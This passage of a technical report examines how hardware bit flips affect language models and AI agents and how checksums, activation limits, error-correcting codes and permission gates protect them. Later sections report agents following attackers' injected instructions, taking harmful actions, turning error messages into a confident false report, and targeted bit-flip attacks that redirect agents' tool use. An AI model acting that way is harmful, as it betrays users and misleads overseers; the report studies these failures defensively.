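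Protecting these neurons would not be enough against random faults. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models in LLMFI's tests, has 13 of them, or about one neuron in 15 million. Random flips in activations would almost never have hit them, yet such flips lowered Phi's score by up to 4.65 points, so nearly all of that loss must have come from faults elsewhere.

Setting a neuron to zero shows whether the model needs it. A bit flip, however, can also turn an unimportant number into one large enough to swamp the important numbers around it. Almost any neuron can cause this kind of damage, just as almost any variable in an ordinary program can crash it by overwriting the wrong memory. The model therefore needs its critical neurons but can fail even when they are intact. A single random fault is also unlikely to disable the whole group, so protecting these neurons makes more sense against a deliberate attack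 or a defect that repeatedly damages the same component.

### Accuracy loss and harm

All these rankings measure how random damage affects a model's output, mostly through its score on a task. A ranking by harm could order the parts differently. Suppose 100 faults in one layer produce ten answers of obvious gibberish, while 100 faults in another produce two normal-looking answers with the wrong dose of a medicine. By accuracy, the first layer is five times as sensitive. But faults in the second could do more harm, because users will discard the gibberish and may act on the wrong dose.

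Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to maths problems and found both distorted text and "subtly wrong" answers, which read normally but contained incorrect information. The subtly wrong answers were the majority in most of their tests. Activation faults distorted the text in about 1% of outputs, while weight faults did so in 13.28%. All the distorted text came from flips in the highest bits. A check for extremely large numbers might therefore remove most of the distorted text but still miss some of the errors that people are least likely to notice.

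An average score can also hide the loss of a particular ability. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) tested eight models under much heavier damage, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers. On 16 short-answer tasks, abilities failed in nearly the same order under four kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Abilities failed first where the intact model scored the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. The models lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones, and failed at answers in a strict format before free-form answers. In function calling, where a model writes a command for other software, 68.4% of the errors caused by damage were formatting errors, and most of these outputs still contained the right function and inputs.

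The order did not hold reliably for long answers, and a single bit flip is far milder than this damage. Still, the result suggests that the abilities a damaged model loses depend partly on how robust each one was, as well as on where the damage occurred. If a model is only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous request than to answer it, a fault too small to affect its exam scores might make it answer. The benchmarks that Huang, Chai, Sun and their colleagues used do not test for this. They consist mainly of exam questions, maths, code, translation and summaries, so a component that is very important for refusals could rank near the bottom.

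## Protecting selected parts of a neural network

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a program can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Detecting a wrong calculation can therefore take much less computation in a language model than in ordinary code, where the usual check is to compute everything twice. Stored weights need separate protection, because a correct calculation with a wrong weight still gives a wrong result.

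### Checking a matrix multiplication

Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of activations, A, by a matrix of weights, W:

```
A = [1 2]     W = [1 0]     Y = AW = [ 5 2]
    [3 4]         [2 1]              [11 4]
```

The check computes the column sums of Y in two ways. Adding the columns of A gives [4, 6], and multiplying that by W gives [16, 6], the expected checksum. Adding the columns of Y directly also gives [16, 6], so the two agree. If a bit flip changes the top-left entry of Y from 5 (0101 in binary) to 13 (1101), the first column adds up to 24 instead of 16, which reveals the fault.

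With a second checksum, the program can locate the error and repair it. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the program multiplies each row by its row number before adding. The first column of Y should then give 1 × 5 + 2 × 11 = 27, but the faulty column gives 35. Both checksums are 8 too high. Dividing the second difference by the first gives 1, so the error is in row 1, and subtracting 8 restores the 5. An error of 8 in row 2 would have raised the second checksum by 16, giving a ratio of 2.

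Real models round their numbers, so the two sums seldom agree exactly. The program has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss a small error.

The overhead depends on the shape of the matrices. If A has 1,000 rows, computing the expected checksum takes about a thousandth as many multiplications as computing Y. But a language model answering a single user processes one token at a time, so A has only one row. Summing each column then just returns A, so the check repeats the entire multiplication. The overhead falls again when the operator processes many requests together.

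The check also misses a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication. Suppose the top-left weight changes from 1 (0001) to 9 (1001). Y becomes [[13, 2], [35, 4]], and its columns add up to [48, 6]. The expected checksum is [4, 6] multiplied by the same faulty weights, which is also [48, 6], so the check passes. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) consider checksum methods unsuitable for errors in stored parameters because the methods protect only the operations.

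The remedy is to compute the checksum earlier, while the weights are known to be correct. The rows of the original W add up to 1 and 3. Multiplying A by these stored sums gives 7 and 15, the correct row totals for Y. With the faulty weight, the rows of Y add up to 15 and 39, so the check fails. This version requires little extra computation even when A has a single row, because it adds only one column to the multiplication. The operator must protect the stored sums and recalculate them whenever the weights change.

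### Checksums on selected layers

Huang and colleagues propose checking multiplications only in layers that shorten a token's list of numbers or keep it the same length, because their fault-injection tests suggested that shortening the list amplifies errors. In each block of Phi, they check the down-projection and the layer that produces attention's final output. They use the first kind of checksum, which is calculated from the weights in use, so it would miss a weight that was corrupted before the calculation.

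Across three models and four sets of questions, the selective checks recovered between 80.04% and 90.31% of the accuracy lost to faults. For example, if faults lower a score from 84% to 80% and protection brings it back to 83.4%, the recovery is 85%. Huang and colleagues call this "fault coverage", but it doesn't measure the share of faults that the checks caught or how harmful the remaining errors were.

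The selected layers account for 30.56% to 32.14% of the matrix operations that full checksum protection would cover. For Phi, this is the two layers' share of the weights in each block, 11/36. These percentages count arithmetic operations, and the running time saved could be quite different, because language models often spend longer fetching data from memory than calculating, and checksums require extra memory reads. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that engineers would have to rewrite a great deal of GPU code to put checksums everywhere.

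They also tried making the down-projections more robust by calculating them with 8-bit integers, which have no exponent bits to flip. This raised Phi's score on the ARC science questions from 81.76% to 83.01% when every run contained a fault, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when there were no faults. The change therefore improves overall accuracy only if faults affect more than about 39% of answers (or 31% on BoolQ's yes/no questions). At the fault rates seen in data centres, it would cause far more wrong answers than it prevented.

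Adding ten worked examples to a prompt that had none raised the ARC score with faults from 78.46% to 81.76% and left the fault-free score about the same. But the model has to process a longer prompt for every question, and very long prompts can lower accuracy.

### Computing the first token twice

Huang and colleagues also propose computing the first token twice to protect answers that depend on it. The model processes the prompt, fills the key-value cache and produces the first token. It then processes the last token of the prompt again, using the existing cache, to produce the first token a second time. If the two results differ, the program discards the attempt and starts again.

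In tests with wrong activations during the prompt or first-token stage, the method detected 82.20% of the faults that reduced accuracy. This "coverage" is a share of harmful test runs, so it isn't comparable with the 80% to 90% for selective checksums, which is a share of lost accuracy. This time the researchers measured the delay directly, and the time to the first token rose by 3.37%.

Most of the missed faults had corrupted the key-value cache before the second computation began. Both computations of the token then used the same wrong context and could produce the same wrong answer, a known weakness of recomputing from a shared input. A corrupted weight could have the same effect.

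The method also assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If the model chooses partly at random, two fault-free runs may differ, and the program would have to compare the scores or reuse the same random choice. The method doesn't protect anything after the first token, so it does little for a long calculation in which the important number comes 50 tokens later.

### Limits on activation values

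*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) protects the later tokens by limiting the size of activations. The most damaging bit flips usually produce a number far outside the layer's normal range. Older methods measured that range in advance on training data, which took up to 217.5 hours on one GPU for the models tested in the paper. If suitable training data isn't available, the limits can come from a different data set, but in a test on one model this made 1.09% to 1.81% of otherwise correct answers wrong, even without faults.

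FT2 instead sets new limits for each answer. While the model produces the first token, FT2 records the highest and lowest activation in each protected layer. It doubles these values and uses them as limits for all later tokens. For example, if a layer's activations range from −6 to 10, the limits are −12 and 20, and a corrupted value of 32,768 becomes 20. FT2 replaces "not a number" values with zero.

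Widening the range was essential, but the exact factor made little difference. With the original range, FT2 cut off so many normal values that one model gave more wrong answers than with no protection. Multiplying the limits by just 1.25 greatly reduced the errors, and Sun, Zhu and colleagues chose a factor of two because it is quick to calculate. Replacing extreme values with the limit rather than zero also matters, because some layers normally contain a few very large activations.

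To save time, FT2 protects only critical layers. A layer is critical if its output reaches the next multiplication by weights without first passing through a scaling step or an activation function, either of which can shrink an extreme value. Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested the rule by protecting every layer except one and injecting faults throughout the model. In GPT-J-6B, 0.75% to 1.82% of runs gave wrong answers when the unprotected layer was critical, compared with 0.29% to 0.38% when it was not.

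The rule is less selective than it sounds, since in Llama2-7B it picks four of the seven weight matrices in each block, which hold about 61% of the block's weights. One of the four is the up-projection, part of the expanding step, which was the most robust in LLMFI's tests. However, LLMFI injected faults into the last block of an unprotected model, while Sun, Zhu and colleagues looked for layers that still need protection when all the others have it. Which layers to protect therefore depends on the type of protection, and a ranking made for checksums may not suit limits on activations.

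Across seven models and three sets of questions, FT2 reduced wrong answers by 92.92% on average. Sun, Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if its meaning was wrong, regardless of wording. FT2 added 3.42% to the running time on average and 8.91% in the worst case. Faults did the most harm in OPT-2.7B with flipped exponent bits, where FT2 cut wrong answers on one set of questions from 9.79% to 0.27%.

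FT2 collects its limits while the model produces the first token, so it cannot apply them to that token. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider this risk negligible because producing the first token took less than 9% of the total time in their tests, and the token is often an unimportant word such as "the". That is reasonable for full sentences but not for yes/no questions, where the first token is the whole answer. FT2 and duplication of the first token would therefore complement each other.

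FT2 also relies on error-correcting memory to protect the weights. If a weight were already wrong when the model produced the first token, the resulting extreme values would presumably raise the limits, and FT2 would not flag such values afterwards. Like any range check, it also can't detect a wrong value that falls within the limits.

A protection that alters values must also do almost no harm when there is no fault. If faults spoil one answer in a million, and the limits spoil one fault-free answer in 10,000, the protection causes about 100 times as many errors as it could prevent. Sun, Zhu and colleagues used 50 questions from each set, which is far too few to rule this out. A checksum is safer in this respect, because a false alarm only makes the system repeat a calculation.

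### Extra copies of the most relevant weights

For stored weights, the simplest selective method is to keep three copies of the important ones and take a majority vote. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, choose the weights with a technique for explaining a network's decisions, called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing the credit for each neuron's value among the inputs that produced it:

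relevance passed to input i = (contribution of i ÷ total contribution) × relevance of the neuron

If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. The team applied variants of this rule to every layer, then ranked the weights and triplicated the top 1%.

They tested two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. With the most relevant 1% of weights protected, AlexNet's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by at most 2% under injected faults. When they protected the largest 1% of weights instead, it fell below 30%. In another test, they measured how much extra memory each method needed to keep the loss of accuracy within 5%. Selection by relevance needed 1%, selection by size needed 21% for AlexNet and 16% for VGG-16, and triplicating everything needed 200%. (Triplicating 1% of the weights adds two copies of each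 and should take 2% more memory, so the 1% figure implies either a smaller selection or a mistake.)

These results are in doubt because the published algorithm injects faults only into the protected weights, so it doesn't test what happens when a fault strikes elsewhere. However, the description of the memory test mentions random faults, so Soroush and colleagues may not have followed the algorithm exactly.

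The algorithm also always flips bit 29 of a 32-bit number. In almost any weight smaller than 2, that exponent bit is 1, and flipping it divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, which makes it practically zero. Relevance scores should predict this kind of damage well, since they identify the weights that contribute most. By contrast, flipping bit 30 can turn even an irrelevant weight into an enormous number. The memory test used a rate of one flip per 10,000 weights, which would mean about 6,000 flips in AlexNet's 60 million weights. If these struck random bits, about 190 would hit bit 30, nearly all of them in unprotected weights. The unprotected weights therefore need at least a check for extreme values.

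### Error-correcting codes for sensitive layers

An error-correcting code can repair weights without storing complete copies. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses one designed for small devices whose memory makes many errors, for instance because it runs at a low voltage to save energy. The method stores each weight as an integer, usually eight bits long, and protects only the highest bits, since flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by a single step.

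SANAI chooses which layers of an image classifier to protect by flipping 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measuring the drop in accuracy. It protects the most sensitive layers first, until it reaches a limit, usually 20% to 40% of all weights. For the language models in the random-error tests, it ranked layers by the size of their weights instead, so those results do not test the ranking by fault injection.

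In the version for language models, SANAI takes the top four bits from each of 12 weights, 48 bits in all, and calculates 88 check bits, which can correct up to 12 flipped bits. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no more memory. This space is limited. By Rahaman and colleagues' formula, SANAI can protect at most about 48% of the weights when it protects three bits of each, or 41% when it protects four.

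The table shows the results for two language models with 40% of their weights protected. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and measure | No errors | 1% of bits flipped | 3% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity (lower is better) | 10.36 | 10.44 | 10.54 | 10.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU score | 62.4% | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
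| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU score | 77.9% | 76.6% | 70.1% | 51.9% |

These error rates are very high. Flipping 1% of the bits in the protected part of a seven-billion-weight model introduces more than 200 million errors. Without protection, this rate raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B to about 3,900 and reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing.

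However, the main tests injected errors only into the protected layers and left the layers holding the check bits intact, which makes correction much easier. With 6% of bits flipped, a group of 48 data bits contains about three errors on average, well within the limit of 12. If the group's 88 check bits had errors at the same rate, together they would contain about eight. Rahaman and colleagues also tried this harder test on an image classifier, ResNet-18. With 12% of bits flipped, including check bits, its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 93.1% when the check bits stayed intact and 10.8% with no protection.

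The perplexity and exam results also differ sharply. With 6% of bits flipped, Qwen2.5-7B predicted text as well as before but lost 26 points on MMLU. Rahaman and colleagues say this is because some check bits in the exam runs had to be stored in the protected layers, where errors could damage them. The perplexity figures therefore show how well the code works when its check bits are error-free, and the exam scores are a better guide to how it works when there isn't enough error-free space to hold them all.

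The team also designed a circuit that checks weights as the processor loads them. It adds 0.41% to the area of a small AI accelerator, but it uses a weaker code and only detects errors, leaving the repair to software.

### A second network that checks the answer

ESupNNet, a method developed by Cano-Páez and colleagues, checks a network's output for signs of damaged weights. An image classifier scores every possible class, and the scores usually follow a pattern. For example, a picture that looks like a handwritten 7 normally gets a very low score for 6, so a high score for 6 when 7 scores highest may indicate a fault. A small second network learns these patterns from the outputs of intact and deliberately corrupted classifiers.

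Using a second network to check the classifier's final scores removes the need to decide which weights are critical, because an error anywhere in the classifier can show up in those scores. The second network increased the number of parameters by only 0.32% to 1.13%. Across five classifiers, it caught 91.45% to 95.40% of the mistakes caused by a corrupted weight or bias, and raised false alarms for 2.57% to 11.99% of correct answers.

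Half of the test examples were errors, but such errors would be very rare in normal use. If damaged weights caused one mistake in every 10,000 images, only about one alarm in 270 would be genuine, even with the best of these results. The test also left out images that the intact classifier gets wrong, which make up 19% of the total for one of the five classifiers, and some of these might trigger alarms too. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and trying again after each alarm. Because a damaged weight stays damaged, an operator could instead wait for a sudden rise in alarms, though some mistakes would get through first.

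### Protecting the whole attention computation

Attention is harder to check than a single multiplication. The model first compares a token's "query" with the "keys" of other tokens to produce scores. A step called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, which the model uses as weights to average the tokens' "values". Checking each step separately requires storing a table of intermediate results that grows with the square of the text's length.

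Dai and colleagues avoid this by running all of attention, including its checks, as a single GPU program. It uses checksums for the multiplications and range limits for parts of softmax. The checks added 13.9% to the running time on average, and the program ran 3.69 to 7.56 times as fast as one that checked each step separately.

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) reduces the overhead further in a specialised chip by using one checksum for the whole attention computation. Suppose two tokens have the values (1, 2) and (3, 5), and attention weights them by 0.25 and 0.75. The output is (2.5, 4.25), which sums to 6.75. The chip also sums each token's values, giving 3 and 8, and takes the same weighted average: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.75. A fault in the output would make the two totals differ.

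In simulations, this check detected 96.94% to 98.87% of injected faults. It increased the chip's area by at most 5.3% and its energy use by less than 1.9%, not counting the memory. Up to 2.66% of the faults struck the checking circuit and caused a false alarm.

According to the published formula, however, the check would miss an error in the proportions. If a fault changed them to 0.5 and 0.5, the output would be (2, 3.5), which adds to 5.5, and the check would also give 5.5. The high detection rate may therefore depend on where the injected faults occurred. Dai and colleagues also check the calculation of the scores, so their method has higher overhead but protects more of the computation.

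Protecting all of attention still leaves most of a typical model's computation unprotected. In Llama2-7B, according to Sun, Zhu and colleagues, the layers that multiply by weights do 94% of the computation for a text of 1,024 tokens. The work inside attention grows with the length of the text, but in a model of the same dimensions it would match the work of those layers only when the model was generating text with about 25,000 tokens of context. A fully protected model would therefore need both the attention methods and checksums on the other layers.

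### When selection is worth the risk

Selective protection saves less when full protection adds less running time, but the danger of choosing the wrong layers stays the same. If checking every multiplication added 10% to the running time, checking 31% of the work might save about seven percentage points. If full checking added only 3%, the saving would be about two points. In both cases, selective checksums would fail to recover 10% to 20% of the lost accuracy. Saving two points of running time might justify that for a service that recommends films, but hardly for a medical system.

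Another way to save time is to check a random sample of multiplications, much as ByteDance's AEGIS does during training. Any operation the sampling covers could be checked on a given run, so sampling is suited to detecting defective chips, which keep making errors until a check catches one. It would miss most transient faults because they happen only once.

Triplicating a selected few of the weights stored in a data centre makes little sense, because the operator normally has a clean copy of the model on disk and only needs to detect the damage and reload. Storing one sum for each row of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix covers every weight and adds only about 0.02% to the number of stored values. Selective protection is more useful on a small device that has no error-correcting memory and no room for extra data, which is the case SANAI addresses.

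Selection also makes sense when a small component affects much of the model and is easy to identify from the design. The expert router and the scaling factors shared by groups of integer weights are good candidates, since checking them adds almost no overhead. FT2's rule is similarly easy to apply because it depends on the model's structure. Selection based on relevance scores or fault injection depends on sample inputs and may lose coverage on new ones, as happened with ordinary programs. An adversary, unlike a random fault, can target the unprotected parts.

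Selective protection is hardest to justify when the operator cares about a rare kind of failure that the ranking did not measure, such as answering a dangerous request. Checksums on every layer would cover the layers responsible without anyone having to identify them.

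## Measuring what a fault does to an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a bank account or a smart-home controller. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next step. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and a fault makes the model write 198 instead of 70. A chatbot would only display the wrong amount, but the agent sends the payment, receives the bank's confirmation, and then treats 198 as correct when it updates the accounts. If the bank instead rejects the payment because it exceeds the invoice, the model has a second chance to write 70, so the wrong output alone doesn't determine whether the task succeeds.

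### Random faults in 6,814 agent runs

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from 6,814 complete runs on 218 tasks. More than 2,400 runs had no fault. In each of the others, the researchers picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits, and left it corrupted until the run ended. The tools and the test environment stayed intact. Since error-correcting memory normally detects two flipped bits in a word, the results apply mainly to errors it fails to detect or to hardware without it.

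The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model turns a request into commands for household devices in a single step. AgentDojo tasks take several steps, and some of the data the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker (prompt injection). Agentic Misalignment puts the agent in situations where it could choose to do something harmful. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The team also tested Qwen3.8-27B and IBM's Granite4.1-30B.

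Most faults did not stop the agent from finishing its task. On HomeBench, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. On AgentDojo, the share of user tasks completed fell from 56.0% to 52.3% for Qwen3.6 and from 32.0% to 28.4% for Granite, but rose from 51.0% to 57.0% for Qwen3.8. Random damage is unlikely to improve a model by six points, so these figures may vary by about that much by chance.

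### When an agent recovers

On AgentDojo, the only multi-turn benchmark of the three, the team counted two kinds of obvious error: malformed tool calls, which the tool cannot accept, and "token storms", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. An agent counted as having recovered if it still completed the user's task correctly.

| Model | Token storms | Recovered | Malformed tool calls | Recovered |
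|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some found that their intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification and rewrote it.

Rubey and colleagues describe the rate of malformed calls as a share of runs in one place and as a share of tool calls in another. For Qwen3.8, only the share of tool calls fits the other results. If 61.4% of runs had contained a malformed call and only 25.9% of those had recovered, the agent could have completed at most 54.5% of its tasks, but it completed 57.0%. The team gives no rate for fault-free runs, in which Qwen3.8 may also write many malformed calls, so the table doesn't show how many the faults caused.

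The zero for token storms is partly due to a benchmark rule that ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. Another system might discard the output and try again, but the second attempt would use the same corrupted weight. In tests on programming tasks with AgentChaos, a tool that corrupts a model's responses before they reach the agent, faults lowered the success rate by 49 percentage points for an agent built as a fixed sequence of steps, but by only 18 points for one that repeatedly revises its work. When every response was faulty, the sturdier designs lost their advantage. AgentChaos imitates network and server faults rather than hardware faults, but a corrupted weight also persists from one response to the next.

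Later steps have a better chance of correcting errors in calculation when those errors are transient. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected such errors into an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model plans the agent's subtasks, and a smaller controller chooses each movement. The agent's success rate collapsed at about two wrong bits per 100 million in the planner, compared with one per 10,000 in the controller, a rate 5,000 times higher. A bad plan can misdirect hundreds of movements, but the controller can correct a bad movement with its next one. Part of the gap may arise because one planner call involves about 50 times as much arithmetic as one controller step, so it probably suffers more errors at the same error rate. The planner also produces a few extremely large activations, which make its normalisation steps more sensitive to errors.

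Retrying an action can cause harm if the first attempt succeeded. For example, if a program crashes just after sending a payment, the agent may have no record that the payment went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, simulated software crashes and repeated requests in an agent that updated tickets and case records. Three simpler designs each performed the same action more than once in 117 of 200 cases. The full design kept a log of actions, gave each one an identifier so that the target system could ignore repeats, and checked that system's records after a crash. It never repeated an action in these tests, but it handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest design. An agent that retries after a hardware fault would need similar precautions.

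### The cost in extra output

Across the three benchmarks, faults increased the average number of output tokens by 38.0%. Rubey and colleagues attribute this increase to recovery, but in their own breakdown, runs with token storms produced 96% of the extra tokens, and on AgentDojo none of those runs recovered. All the other runs together account for an increase of only about 1.5%.

The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical run. On HomeBench it rose by 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505, while the medians across the benchmarks rose by 3.8% to 16.6%. On AgentDojo, which stopped many storms early, output rose by 5.6% and the number of turns fell by 5.1%. A simple check for repetition would probably remove most of the extra output.

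### Valid commands with the wrong content

Some faults made the content of a command wrong while the model remained fluent and its commands correctly formatted. In Rubey and colleagues' examples, an agent misinterpreted a number, changed a transaction without justification, or escalated a problem to the wrong recipient. They give no count of such errors and leave their frequency to future work. A format check would accept all three commands. A permission check might stop a payment to a forbidden account, but not a permitted payment of the wrong amount.

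A related experiment on a model without tools did count harmful changes. Many services begin every conversation with the same instructions and keep one shared copy of the resulting key-value cache, so a flipped bit there can affect many users. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped bits in such a copy while Qwen3-8B answered questions. Of the correct answers that changed after a flip in the highest digit bit, only 2.3% became wrong in a programming test, compared with 59% in a test of short factual questions. A program can be written in many ways and still work, whereas a short answer usually can't change much without becoming wrong.

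The shared instructions also told the model to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips in that bit, the model began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim, for example that redness could mean an infection needing treatment. This happened in 12 of 2,670 trials, on only two of the 89 medical requests. Across the tests, almost all wrong answers were to questions that the intact model sometimes got wrong when it chose its words partly at random. Because these errors looked like ordinary mistakes, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the stored cache instead of monitoring the answers.

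### Faults and safety-related behaviour

The first three rows of the table show how often the agents in AgentDojo followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The last three show how often the agents in Agentic Misalignment took a harmful action.

| Behaviour | Model | Without faults | With random faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed injected instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Followed injected instructions | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
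| Followed injected instructions | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Took a harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Took a harmful action | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Took a harmful action | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

On average, random faults barely changed how susceptible the agents were to injected instructions. Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task. This keeps a broken agent that does nothing from counting as safe, but it also excludes runs in which a fault made the agent abandon the user's task and carry out the attacker's instead.

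Individual faults can have much larger effects. The team chose one fault that had caused Qwen3.6 to follow injected instructions and ran the damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. The attacker's success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the share of user tasks completed went from 56.0% to 58.0%. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace messaging service, the attacker's success rate rose from 57.0% to 92.0%. The researchers picked this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

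The harmful-action results are weaker evidence. The rate rose by 8.9 points for Qwen3.6 and fell slightly for the other two models, and a separate classifier's results changed in the same directions. The team reports no significance tests. All the fault-free rates are multiples of 1/18, so they may come from as few as 18 distinct scenarios. If so, the rise for Qwen3.6 amounts to fewer than two scenarios.

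### Loud and quiet tool failures

An agent with an intact model can still receive wrong information from a tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this in 1,920 trials with six models and 24 tasks. Most trials had one fault in a tool. In the three "loud" types of fault, the agent received an error message because the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the fourth, "quiet" type, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. These were all software faults, but a bit flip in a database could produce the same kind of quiet error.

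Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with loud faults and 58.8% of trials with quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they recognised wrong values. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering did no better overall. They reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery.

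Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as after a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same model and task matched only 63.3% of the time, which is the fair baseline. The recovery rate after a quiet fault was 60.4%, well within ordinary variation of that baseline. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%. But if an agent reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user, the environment doesn't change, so the run would still count as recovered.

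Kraishan tried adding an instruction to check every result on two models and found no clear difference. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success with temporary quiet errors from 6.75% to 43.25%. Even with the warning, nine models recovered from quiet errors about 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones.

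### Silent failures in a running system

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows in advance which runs contain a fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures that occurred over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent Wu designed and operates. The failures came from software, configuration and operations, not hardware.

In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error messages were stored with the material for a daily summary. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a normal report. In another, the agent saved some notes under a file name that had a special meaning for the system, and for 13 hours every reply it sent was blank.

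The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so this does not mean that the tests were useless. Percentages from one system also may not apply to others. In a review of 15 of the incidents, the existing checks could not have fully caught any. Twelve involved a kind of problem that no check had ever covered, much like the unprotected operating-system data in Toyota's software. A hardware fault that garbled stored text could lead to the same kind of false report, since the model would turn the damaged text into fluent prose that hid the evidence of the fault.

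### What a ranking by accuracy leaves out

The replayed AgentDojo fault would rank at the very bottom by its effect on accuracy, but near the top by the attacker's success. The agent completed slightly more of its tasks with the fault than without it, so the measured harm to accuracy is zero or less, and a calculation based on accuracy of what to protect within a budget would never select that weight. The agent's final answers may not reveal a change in its actions either. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberately chosen flips could change which tool an agent used while leaving at least 90% of its final outputs the same.

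An average over many faults can hide a rare harmful one, even when testers measure conduct instead of accuracy. The main experiment by Rubey and colleagues used a new random fault in every faulty run, whereas in service a corrupted weight would persist from one request to the next. Suppose that one fault in 100 raises the attacker's success rate from 31% to 43% and the others have no effect. The average then rises by only 0.12 percentage points. Testers would need about 2.3 million independent runs with faults, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level.

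Testing one such fault by itself takes only about 250 runs of each kind. A sample of 300 random faults has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Testing each of the 300 on 250 tasks would take 75,000 faulty runs, plus repeats to rule out chance results. This is still a lot of computation, but it can find a dangerous fault that would not show up in the average. The testers would have to record every tool call, with its recipient and amounts, and judge the harm of each action as well as whether the agent finished the task.

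Random sampling would still miss very rare faults. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 300 random flips did no harm to a model controlling a simulated robot, but a few deliberately chosen flips made it fail every time. Checksums on every layer would remove the need to search for such flips in stored weights.

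## Protecting tool permissions and task instructions

An agent's permissions, spending limits, approval records and written instructions are explicit state, meaning ordinary data with names and known locations. Engineers can therefore protect them as they protect the train's speed limit, by keeping a reference copy. If the value in use differs from the copy without an authorised change, they know that something has gone wrong and what the error means. For example, if a $500 spending limit becomes $4,596, the agent can overspend by $4,096. A checksum can also reveal that a model's weight has changed, but not how the model's behaviour has changed.

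### A payment under a 500-dollar limit

Suppose the owner of a small firm lets an agent make payments of up to $500 and asks it to pay a supplier's $320 invoice. If the limit exists only in the model's instructions, the model has to apply it correctly every time. It is safer to store the limit outside the model and put a small program, called a gate, between the agent and the bank. The model proposes a payment, and the gate checks it against the limit before sending it.

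The gate keeps two copies of the limit, each with its own checksum, in different parts of memory so that one particle is unlikely to damage both. A 32-bit checksum detects any single flipped bit and misses random damage only about once in four billion cases. If the bit worth 4,096 flips in one copy, that copy fails its checksum and the gate restores it from the other. If both checksums are valid but the limits differ, perhaps because an update stopped halfway, the gate refuses the payment and alerts the owner. The gate rereads the limit just before every payment because a value it read earlier may be out of date or damaged.

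When the owner raises the limit to $800, the update has to change both copies and both checksums together. A version number prevents the gate from restoring the old limit from a backup. The change also has to arrive by a route the model cannot write to, such as a settings page with its own login. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) points out that if an operator's authority consists only of words in the conversation, a model cannot reliably tell a genuine update from a forged one.

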